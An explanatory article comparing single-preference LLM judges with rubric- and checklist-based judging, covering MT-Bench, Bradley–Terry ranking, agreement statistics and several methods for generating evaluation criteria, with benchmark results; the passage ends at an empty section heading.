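# Finer evaluation criteria for language-model judges, compared with single-preference judging

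## What a preference judge reports, and what explicit criteria add

A judge is a language model that assesses the output of another model or a person. Developers use judges because much of what a chatbot writes has no single right answer that a program could check, and because human readers are slow and expensive. Judges now rank models and supply reward signals for training.

In preference judging, the judge sees two outputs and reports only which is better overall. The alternative is to give the judge a criterion, which is a stated quality or requirement, and ask whether or how well an output meets it. A rubric is a set of criteria, with any scales, level descriptions and weights that belong to them. The two approaches can produce different verdicts on the same pair of answers, and they give a developer different amounts of information to act on.

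### Preference judging and the scores it produces

The preference format became standard in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, introduced two benchmarks. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. On MT-Bench, the team compared the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with those of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. Where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 and the humans picked the same answer 85% of the time, and two humans agreed 81% of the time. When the team included ties, and also counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the answers were swapped, the figures for the opening questions fell to 66% and 63%. Far stronger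 judges have since replaced GPT-4, but the format has lasted, and *FairJudge* (2026) still cites the two benchmarks as having established scalable evaluation by pairwise comparison.

The default MT-Bench prompt already includes some criteria. It instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then output A, B, or C for a tie. The explanation may mention some of these six qualities, but the judge need not rule on each, and the letter doesn't show how it weighed depth against accuracy. Zheng and colleagues listed this among their limitations and suggested separating the dimensions in later work.

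Ranking many models from such choices takes a further step. A plain win rate will not do, because it ignores the strength of the opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a score $u_i$ and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

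Two competitors with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the leader's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks language models by this method, which replaced the Elo ratings, a system from chess, that earlier versions of the site displayed. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same formula is used to train reward models. In training, the competitors are single responses, and the score is a function that the reward model learns from human choices.

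The Arena team collected votes because, as Chiang and colleagues wrote, it is difficult to set a consistent grading rubric across so many users, whereas anyone can say which of two replies they like better. But reducing these votes to scores can lose information. Among $n$ competitors there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise win probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model describes them all with $n-1$ free numbers. For ten models, that means describing 45 probabilities with nine numbers. Nothing is lost if one underlying order exists. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of scores can reproduce them, and Fang and colleagues count this among the model's main limitations.

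A judge's preferences can be circular when it compares answers on several qualities at once. Suppose answer X ranks first on accuracy, second on clarity and last on brevity. Y ranks first on clarity, second on brevity and last on accuracy, and Z ranks first on brevity, second on accuracy and last on clarity. A judge that picks whichever answer wins on two of the three qualities will prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Each choice is reasonable, but a single score per answer cannot express all three. Separate verdicts on accuracy, clarity and brevity would show why the preferences are circular.

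### Rubrics, from the classroom to the prompt

The word "rubric" comes from educational assessment, where teachers and examiners mark essays that have no answer key. In its strict sense there, a rubric includes both criteria and a description of work at each level of quality, so a list of yes/no items counts only as a checklist. Research on language models uses the term more loosely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, and adapts a scale of three granularities from education.

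A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, even when it lists many qualities for the judge to consider. An analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension, say 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality into minimal yes/no questions, and a rubric made up entirely of such questions is also called a checklist. Chen and colleagues place MT-Bench in the holistic class, which they regard more as a precursor of rubric-based evaluation than as a full member of it. In teaching, the choice between one overall mark and separate marks has mostly depended on purpose, since an overall mark is quicker to give and separate marks are more useful to a student who wants to improve.

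An invented example shows the difference. A user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains and wants no more than two sentences. Answer A reads: "Air pressure falls with altitude. Water therefore boils at a lower temperature, so the pot is less hot than it would be at sea level. Give the pasta a few extra minutes." Answer B reads: "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains because the air there is colder. Give the pasta a few extra minutes." A preference judge would probably choose A, since B has the cause wrong. A judge that cares more about following instructions might choose B. Either way the output is one letter. A checklist of four criteria gives this instead:

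| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| States that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude | yes | yes |
| Names lower air pressure as the cause | yes | no |
| Tells the cook what to do | yes | yes |
| Keeps to two sentences | no | yes |

The reason for any disagreement is now clear. A broke the length limit, and B made a factual error. But a simple count gives each answer three out of four, a tie, although most readers would call the factual error the worse fault. Which fault matters more now depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the criterion verdicts into an overall one. A preference judge does the same weighing but doesn't show it.

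*G-EVAL* by Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) has the judge rate one text on one named quality at a time. For coherence in news summaries, the prompt gives a scale from 1 to 5 and a definition: a summary should build "from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". The model first writes its own evaluation steps from this definition, then gives a score. Because judges tend to give the same whole number repeatedly, G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4, the result is 3.4.

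With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval reached an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings on SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items, from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relation to −1 for reversed order. The best earlier metric compared scored 0.474. For coherence, removing the description lowered the correlation from 0.582 to 0.513, while removing the steps the judge wrote for itself lowered it only to 0.564. A reply from the same year, *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (2023), found that the self-written steps do not always help, but that asking the judge to explain its rating consistently helps. These results leave the comparison with preference judging open, because Liu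 and colleagues tested G-Eval against other automatic metrics but not against a judge that picked the better of two summaries.

### Two choices that often change together

MT-Bench and G-Eval differ in more than their use of criteria. The MT-Bench comparison shows the judge two outputs and G-Eval shows it one. Judging two outputs against each other is pairwise, and judging one output alone is pointwise. Whether the judge gives one overall verdict or several separate ones is an independent matter, so there are four combinations:

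| | One overall question (holistic judging) | A verdict on each criterion (analytic judging) |
|---|---|---|
| One output (pointwise) | "Rate this answer from 1 to 10." | "Does this answer name the right cause? Does it keep to two sentences?" |
| Two outputs (pairwise) | "Which answer is better?" | "Which answer explains the cause better? Which keeps closer to the length limit?" |

The columns group judges by the verdict they return. The MT-Bench prompt lists six qualities, but the judge returns only a single letter, so it belongs in the left column.

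Studies that report a gain for rubrics over preferences often compare the bottom left cell with the top right, and so change both things at once. Pombal, Rei and Martins show why that matters in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They measured judges' tendency to favour their own outputs on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas" that a program can check, so the correct verdicts were known. The bias was significantly worse in pairwise comparison than with yes/no criteria on a single output. But it was about as low as with separate criteria when the judge saw a single output and gave only one number, its estimate of the share of requirements that the answer met. The improvement therefore seems to come largely from showing the judge one output at a time.

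A judge can compare two outputs or score one at a time. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but a judge that scores one output at a time may miss small differences between two good answers. In the 2023 MT-Bench experiments, GPT-4 matched human choices 85% of the time in either format when ties were left out. With ties included, it matched them on the opening questions 66% of the time when comparing pairs and 60% when scoring single answers.

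### Accuracy, consistency and informativeness

A claim that one way of judging is "better" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Accuracy is how often a judge's verdict matches the human label (the human verdict used as the standard) or a known correct answer. Consistency is how often verdicts stay the same when the run, wording, presentation order or judge changes. Informativeness is how much a reader learns from the criterion verdicts beyond the overall verdict.

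Pombal and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways, as the share of single-criterion verdicts that are right and as the share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the right order. Only the second measure applies to a preference judge. A rubric judge's 90% on single criteria and a preference judge's 80% on pairs are therefore scores on different tasks.

Raw percentages also flatter judges, because two raters who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance, then

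$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two judges agree on 80 of 100 items and each says yes 70% of the time, they would both say yes by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both say no on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each had said yes half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

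Gaps of this size are common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement between judge and experts and a kappa of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label in 84.9% of cases with a kappa of only 0.511. The warning about raw percentages still holds, but the paper attributes the gap to a balanced split between A, B and tie, which is hard to reconcile with the kappa formula. A balanced three-way split would make chance agreement one third and kappa about 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 implies chance agreement near 0.69, so either the labels were unbalanced or the calculation differed from the standard one.

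Correlation, the usual measure for scores on a scale, doesn't show whether a judge scores consistently too high or too low. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a judge that consistently scores 0.3 points below the human raters. Its correlation with them can be 0.95 while its kappa is 0.45. Such a judge is fine for ranking answers but unreliable for deciding whether an answer passes a fixed mark.

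Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no human labels, but it is easily mistaken for accuracy. A judge that answers yes to everything is perfectly consistent. If the right verdict is yes for 70% of items, that judge is also 70% accurate, yet its kappa is 0. Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 kept its verdict when two similar answers swapped places. It did in 65% of cases, and in 77.5% when the prompt included three worked examples of good judgments. They kept the plain prompt as their default, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

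Informativeness can fail even when the other two hold. In the pasta example, the checklist is useful because the two answers fail different criteria, so whoever maintains the model behind answer B learns that it needs better physics but no change to its brevity. If every answer passed or failed all four criteria together, the four verdicts would give no more information than one. The same happens when an overall impression influences each score, which psychologists call the halo effect.

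## Where the criteria come from

The four criteria for the pasta question were easy to write because the question is simple and both answers were available. A developer judging answers to thousands of prompts needs another source of criteria. Experts can write them, as physicians did for the medical benchmark HealthBench, but this takes a lot of their time. Most recent methods therefore have a language model write the criteria. These methods differ mainly in what they give the model to work from, which may be only the instruction, some sample answers, a record of which answer won a comparison, or criteria that experts wrote for similar prompts.

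Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, sort the published methods into five types:

- **Direct:** a model turns the instruction into a checklist in one step.
- **Contrastive:** a model compares better and worse answers to the same prompt and turns the differences into criteria.
- **Deductive:** a model breaks dimensions that experts have defined into specific questions, as in CheckEval.
- **Inductive:** a model generalises from feedback, such as reviewers' comments.
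- **Interactive:** a model extracts criteria from records of people and models thinking aloud while they evaluate.

Direct and contrastive methods produce a new checklist for each prompt, while the other methods produce one for a whole dataset. Any of these methods can include a final clean-up step, such as merging duplicate questions. Chen and colleagues instead group rubrics by what their criteria are based on: task requirements, model behaviour, or outside knowledge such as professional standards.

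### Fixed dimensions for every prompt

The simplest approach is to use one list of qualities for all prompts. G-Eval did this for news summaries, and *FLASK* (2023) extended the idea to general chatbot use with a list of 12 skills. Not every skill matters for every prompt, so the dataset labels each prompt with the skills it requires, its subject domain and its difficulty. Developers can then break down a model's results by all three. *FLASK* reported that, with the models of 2023, this finer scoring brought model-based scores closer to human ones and made them less sensitive to changes in style.

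A fixed list of criteria can be applied to a new prompt without extra work, and it keeps scores comparable, but a criterion general enough for every prompt often fits almost every answer. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench questions with judges from the Qwen family of open models. The judges had to score a physician's answer above a bad one. They used no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that many questions share, or the physicians' own criteria for the question at hand. The question-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy. With coarser criteria, the judges often marked the same ones as met for both answers, which produced many ties. However, the test favoured specific criteria, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy the criteria of unrelated questions, so they were likely to miss what the specific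 criteria check.

### A checklist from the instruction alone

TICK, which Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the list specific to the prompt. A language model turns the instruction into yes/no questions, each about one requirement, without access to any output. The judge then answers the questions for a given output, and the score is the share of yes answers.

An invented example shows how such a list differs from those of later methods. A user writes: "My flight was cancelled. Write a short email to the airline asking for a refund." From the instruction alone, a model might write:

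- Is the text an email to the airline?
- Does it mention that the flight was cancelled?
- Does it ask for a refund?
- Is it short?
- Is the tone polite?

All but the last of these criteria restate the instruction. That makes the list easy to check against what the user wanted, but any competent chatbot will pass every item, so two competent answers will tie.

Cook and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with one another more when they scored answers with a generated checklist than without one.

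Zhou and Tan ran TICK's method on 100 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with an agreed winner. GPT-5 mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 applied them. The better answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. They did not include a preference judge in this run for comparison.

Studies comparing criteria written from the prompt with preference judging have found mixed results. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite choose between two answers given the rubric. Accuracy averaged 71.3% over ten test sets, compared with 64.9% without a rubric. Nearly half of the gain came from one test set on precise instruction-following, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

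Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that GPT-4o judged much less accurately when it used criteria it had written from the prompt alone. They tested it on 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o picked the right answer 55.6% of the time as a preference judge and 42.9% of the time with its own criteria, which is worse than guessing. Ties may explain part of this, because generic criteria give many equal scores and an answer wins under their rule only if its score is strictly higher.

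### Criteria from preferred and rejected answers

Contrastive methods start from pairs of answers in which one is already preferred. In OpenRubrics, a language model receives the prompt, the answers and their ranking, and writes a rubric of criteria that explain the ranking. Each criterion is either a hard rule, which states an explicit requirement of the prompt, or a principle, which describes a general quality such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair again with the rubric, and the rubric is kept only if the model picks the answer that was originally preferred.

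The surviving rubrics become training data for two models. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, because the better answer isn't known when the judge is in use. The other learns to make one overall choice between two answers, given the rubric.

In the airline example, suppose the preferred email has a subject line, leaves a space for the booking reference and asks for the money back on the original card. The rejected one has none of these and offers to accept a voucher. A contrastive method might write:

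- Leaves a space for the booking reference.
- Asks for money and does not offer to accept a voucher.
- Tells the airline how to pay the refund.
- Has a subject line.

None of these is in the instruction, and each of them separates the two answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Rubric-RM-8B in this way from Qwen3-8B, and it averaged 70.1% on the same ten test sets. Qwen3-8B without this training averaged 57.7% when it wrote its own rubrics and judged with them. Training changed both the rubric writer and the judge, so the gap doesn't show how much the better rubrics contributed.

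*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the rubrics. It adds a stage before the rubrics are written, in which a model picks the dimensions that matter for the prompt and assesses each answer on them. The model must quote the passages of the instruction and the answer that support its assessment. A model then condenses the differences between the two assessments into a few criteria, and a filter again removes rubrics that fail to reproduce the original choice. A Qwen3-8B model trained on 3,000 such examples writes the rubrics, and an unmodified Qwen3-8B judges with them.

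This judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks of answer pairs (RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB). Qwen3-8B reached 76.4% with no rubric, and 79.0% with rubrics from a generator whose training examples had skipped the assessment stage. The advantage over that simpler generator was largest, at 86.1% against 75.0%, on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small content errors and resists being swayed by length and formatting.

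In one RM-Bench case, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long report with headings that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the report. CDRRM produced two hard rules, that the summary must not break off and that it must not contain headings or bullet points nobody requested. With these rules, the judge chose the paragraph. The first rule would suit any summary, but the second isn't in the prompt, and it is hard to say whether the user would have minded headings.

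The rubric writer in CDRRM can be this specific because it reads both answers first, though it doesn't see the label. The drawback is that nobody sets the standard in advance, so the model could form a preference and then write rules to justify it. The accuracy figures can't rule that out.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested more directly whether contrasting answers produces better criteria. They learn one large bank of criteria from preference pairs and select six for each prompt before seeing any answer. To build the bank, they ask a model what distinguishes two answers. When they instead asked it what makes a good answer, accuracy on RubricBench, a set of deliberately hard pairs, fell from 82.8% to 73.5%.

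### How a bias in the preferences becomes a criterion

The filter in contrastive methods checks a rubric only against the recorded choice. If that choice was a mistake, the filter keeps rubrics that repeat the mistake and removes those that would correct it. Suppose annotators tend to prefer longer answers. A model explaining their choices will write criteria such as "covers the topic in depth", which will pass because they predict those choices. A criterion that rewards brevity will fail, even where the user wanted a short answer. In the airline example, "has a subject line" can pass even if nobody cared about subject lines.

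Some of the recorded choices come from models rather than people. In OpenRubrics, two reward models ranked the answers to the science and medical prompts, so the rubrics for those prompts explain the models' rankings.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their bank inherits the systematic biases of the judge they used in training. One of their failure cases may be an example. A user asked for a polished version of a graduate school self-introduction. Answer A gave four bullet points of advice, and answer B gave the full revised text. The bank's criteria on clear structure and coherence favoured A, while a human-written criterion that the answer should return a revised text and not an analysis favoured B. The bank had no criterion for whether an answer does the job. A single case can't show why, but such a gap is likely if both answers in most training pairs at least attempt the task, because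 comparing two such answers wouldn't produce that criterion.

One advantage of written criteria over a reward model with the same bias is that a person can read them and delete the bad ones.

### Splitting coarse criteria and removing bad ones

Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), the method that Shen and colleagues propose, needs no record of preferences. It works from eight sample answers to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro:

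1. A model writes a first list of criteria from the prompt and the samples.
2. A model checks each criterion against the samples. If more than two samples meet it, the criterion is too coarse, and the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter removes criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that overlap with others on the list.
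4. The splitting and filtering repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

For the airline email, all eight samples would ask for a refund, so that criterion would split. The list might become:

- Asks for the full fare, including fees.
- Asks for payment to the original card.
- Sets a date by which the airline should reply.
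- Stays under 100 words.

The overlap filter would remove "requests a prompt reply" as a near-duplicate. The other filter would remove "describes the user's distress in detail" if the weak model's emails did more of that. TICK's list includes a refund request, and this one specifies the kind of refund. This list is also stricter than anything the user wrote, and an email could fail several items and still serve its purpose.

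The argument for a longer list is statistical. Suppose each criterion votes +1 or −1 on a pair, and its vote averages $\mu$ in the direction of the better answer, with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. For $m$ criteria with equal weights, Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

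If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the limit falls with every added criterion. If they are correlated, $m$ criteria are worth only $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are worth 2.5 independent ones, twenty are worth 3.0, and no number of criteria is worth more than 3.3. Splitting therefore adds little unless the new criteria measure different things, which is why the method needs the overlap filter. The formula also assumes that every criterion points the right way on average, which the weak-model filter is meant to make more likely.

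The JudgeBench results, in per cent, separate the steps. In each column the same model wrote the criteria and judged:

| Criteria | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None (preference judging) | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| RRD, lower weights for correlated criteria | 73.3 | 64.8 |

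For GPT-4o, 11 of the 18 points gained over preference judging came from showing sample answers to the model, before any criteria were split. The result also depended on who wrote the samples, and RRD with equal weights reached only 57.4% when they all came from GPT-4o. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so some criteria may have passed Gemini's solutions on to the judge. That can't be the whole explanation, because RRD also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Chatbot Arena's human votes from 67.1% to 73.7%.

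The gain didn't carry over to RubricBench. Sun and colleagues reproduced RRD there with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and the judge scored 57.6%. The same judge scored 59.0% with rubrics it wrote in one pass and 55.2% without rubrics.

Shen and colleagues warn that too much splitting can produce criteria about quirks of the samples, and that the weak-model filter can mislead where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal. They recommend switching the filter off in those cases.

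Some filtering does seem necessary. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used RRD's prompt for the first list, without its loop, to generate 12,920 criteria for chats in Brazilian Portuguese. It then removed 34.9% of them because all 16 test models passed or all failed, because the best models failed and the worst passed, or because the verdict changed between identical runs.

### Borrowing experts' criteria and testing new ones

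A general-purpose model may lack knowledge of what matters in a specialist field. RubricRAG supplies that knowledge from a store of questions for which experts have written rubrics. For a new question, the system finds the most similar stored questions (20 in the HealthBench test) and gives their rubrics to the model as examples.

Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions and a smaller Qwen3 model score answers with them. The Spearman rank correlation between these scores and those from the physicians' rubrics was 0.426 when Qwen3-14B saw no examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with retrieved ones. These figures measure closeness to the physicians' rubrics, not accuracy on pairs of answers.

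Retrieval also reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the generated rubric from 56.4% to 41.2%, but it raised the share of near-duplicate pairs of criteria from 12.6% to 17.0%. For example, for a question about complications in labour at a rural health post, one criterion rewarded advice to transfer the patient and another penalised its absence, so the same point counted twice.

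In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test every new criterion before accepting it. The rubric starts empty, and a model proposes adding a criterion or splitting an existing one. The model then writes two pairs of answers. In the first pair, one answer meets the new criterion and the other is a lightly edited copy that breaks it. For the second pair, the model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits a copy to meet it. The criterion enters the rubric only if a judge prefers the answer that meets it in both pairs.

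The second pair rules out criteria that only seem useful. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion says that the answer should check the options in at least two steps. Cutting the steps out of a good answer leaves only "29", which loses to the original, so the criterion passes the first test. But an answer that gives a sound reason in one step is just as good, so the criterion fails the second.

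Comparing answers written to fit each rubric works better than reading the criteria. When Yang and colleagues planted a plausible but harmful criterion in HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40% of the time from the text and 91% of the time from the answers.

Yang and colleagues also compared several methods under the same conditions. GPT-4.1 mini checked each answer against each criterion, all criteria counted equally, and a tie earned half a point. No method saw the test answers before writing its criteria, so CDRRM is not among them. The figures are average accuracy in per cent:

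| Method | JudgeBench (4 sets) | RM-Bench (4 sets) | RewardBench, hard chat | All 9 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a rubric | 68.1 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| TICK | 68.0 | 75.0 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| RRD, equal weights | 73.5 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 71.5 |
| Rubric writer from OpenRubrics | 63.3 | 69.6 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| Rubrics on Trial | 79.4 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 79.2 |

TICK did about as well as a plain request. RRD did better than the plain request on JudgeBench but worse on chat and safety prompts. Its accuracy on safety prompts was 76.4%, against 86.1% for the plain request, which fits the warning about refusals and caution. The rubric writer from OpenRubrics came last, but Liu, Xu and colleagues had designed it for a judge trained to use its rubrics. The table ranks ways of writing criteria but has no row for preference judging, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats a direct choice.

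Rubrics on Trial has the best overall score, but its largest gain, from 62.1% to 89.6%, was on JudgeBench's reasoning questions, where the criteria can contain the solution. In the prime-number example, the rubric includes the criterion "Select (C) 29", so the judge doesn't have to work out which number is prime. Part of the gain may therefore come from the rubric writer's ability to solve the problems. The size of the gain depends heavily on which model writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench as a whole, Rubrics on Trial beat the plain request by 11 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, and by 3 points when GPT-4.1 did.

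## How model-written criteria compare with human-written ones

The experiments described so far compare automatic methods with one another or with no rubric at all. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written rubrics with rubrics written by the judges themselves, keeping the judge and the answers the same. On average, judges matched the human label 26 percentage points more often with the human-written rubrics.

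### The RubricBench experiment

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers with a recorded human preference. They come from existing datasets such as HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, and cover chat, coding, science and maths, instruction-following and safety. Zhang and colleagues wanted pairs that a superficial judge would get wrong, so they kept a pair only if at least one of these conditions held:

- The prompt makes several demands, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to grandparents, for example, means avoiding jargon.
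- The rejected answer looks better on the surface, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
- Judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they evaluated the pair.

Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their drafts, keeping the criteria they agreed on and removing subjective or inessential ones. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes/no criteria, usually 4 to 6.

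Each judge then chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. When it had a rubric, it ruled on every criterion for both answers in one call and then named a winner. The table gives the share of pairs, in per cent, in which the judge chose the answer that people preferred:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
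|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge was 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with its own. The gains from using a self-written rubric instead of none varied much more between judges. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points, GPT-4o mini gained 6.5, and the other five gained between 1.6 and 4.4. Sun and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.4, which was 61.1% accurate without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. When they repeated the human-rubric test with GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 83.1%, close to the original figure.

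### What the generated criteria leave out

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues compared criteria generated by five methods with human-written ones. A language model counted two criteria as matching only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria that the method found | Generated criteria that match no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
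| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Even the best method missed almost half of the human criteria, and most of the criteria each method produced didn't match any human ones. CheckEval did best, probably because it starts from dimensions that people have defined.

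Zhang and colleagues call the last column a hallucination rate, but that term is too strong because a criterion the annotators didn't write may still be reasonable. The figures also depend on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared generated criteria with physicians' criteria on HealthBench. Their overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.5 with a graded measure of similarity and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other. Dhole and Agichtein also found that rubrics closer to the human ones do not necessarily lead to better judgments. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence of a gap than the matching figures, which mainly help to explain it.

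Missing criteria can reverse a verdict. In one case, a user asks for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and wants it "to handle all the cases". No short program can do that. Answer A is a partial converter that claims to handle everything. Answer B explains that full conversion is infeasible and offers code for a limited subset.

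The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, state which cases it supports and which it excludes, and implement the supported ones. B wins under this rubric. The model's rubric instead checks for particular programming libraries and a design pattern, none of which the user requested, and requires the answer to cover "all the cases". Under that rubric, A wins because it passes the implementation checks, while B fails for being incomplete. When a model turns each phrase of an instruction into a check, its rubric doesn't test whether the instruction makes sense.

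The same literalness explains the results on safety prompts. One prompt asks for a detailed, gruesome description of a real singer's body. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the model's rubric requires the details, so a refusal fails the model's rubric. On the safety pairs, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 33.8% with no rubric, 31.3% with its own and 95.0% with the human one. With only about 80 pairs, the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference of over 60 points is too large to be chance.

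Zhang and colleagues had models write up to 32 rubrics per prompt, but adding rubrics did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at around 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics also made little difference. Adding human-written criteria did help, raising Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two randomly chosen criteria per prompt to 85.3% with up to eight. The formula from Shen and colleagues implies that extra criteria add little when their errors are correlated, and rubrics from one model are likely to share the same omissions.

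A small test with human judges suggests that model-written rubrics do worse because of their criteria, not because models apply them poorly. Two annotators judged 100 pairs and chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. The annotators did not judge any pairs without a rubric, so the test doesn't show whether the human rubrics helped them or Gemini's misled them.

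### Errors that remain with human rubrics

Even with the human rubric, most of the judges chose the wrong answer in 15 to 18% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge often identifies the decisive criterion but doesn't act on it. In one case, a user needed to fix a function that spaces out planets, and the rubric required a complete replacement that could be pasted into the program. The judge noted that answer B did not provide one, but chose B for its better explanation.

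Judges also gave criteria different weights than people would. One rubric required a screenplay about a real National Football League quarterback. The judge found that both answers failed this requirement and chose the one that met the other four criteria, although Zhang and colleagues regard the real name as essential. Some rubrics did not determine a winner, because both answers met every criterion.

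The SQL instruction also appears among these errors. Here the paper says answer B compiles but has only comments where the conversion should happen, and it counts the judge's choice of B as a mistake. In the earlier account, B worked and was the correct choice. Either the benchmark has two pairs for this instruction or the two accounts contradict each other. If the accounts are contradictory, some of the remaining errors may be labeling errors.

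### Whether the benchmark overstates the gap

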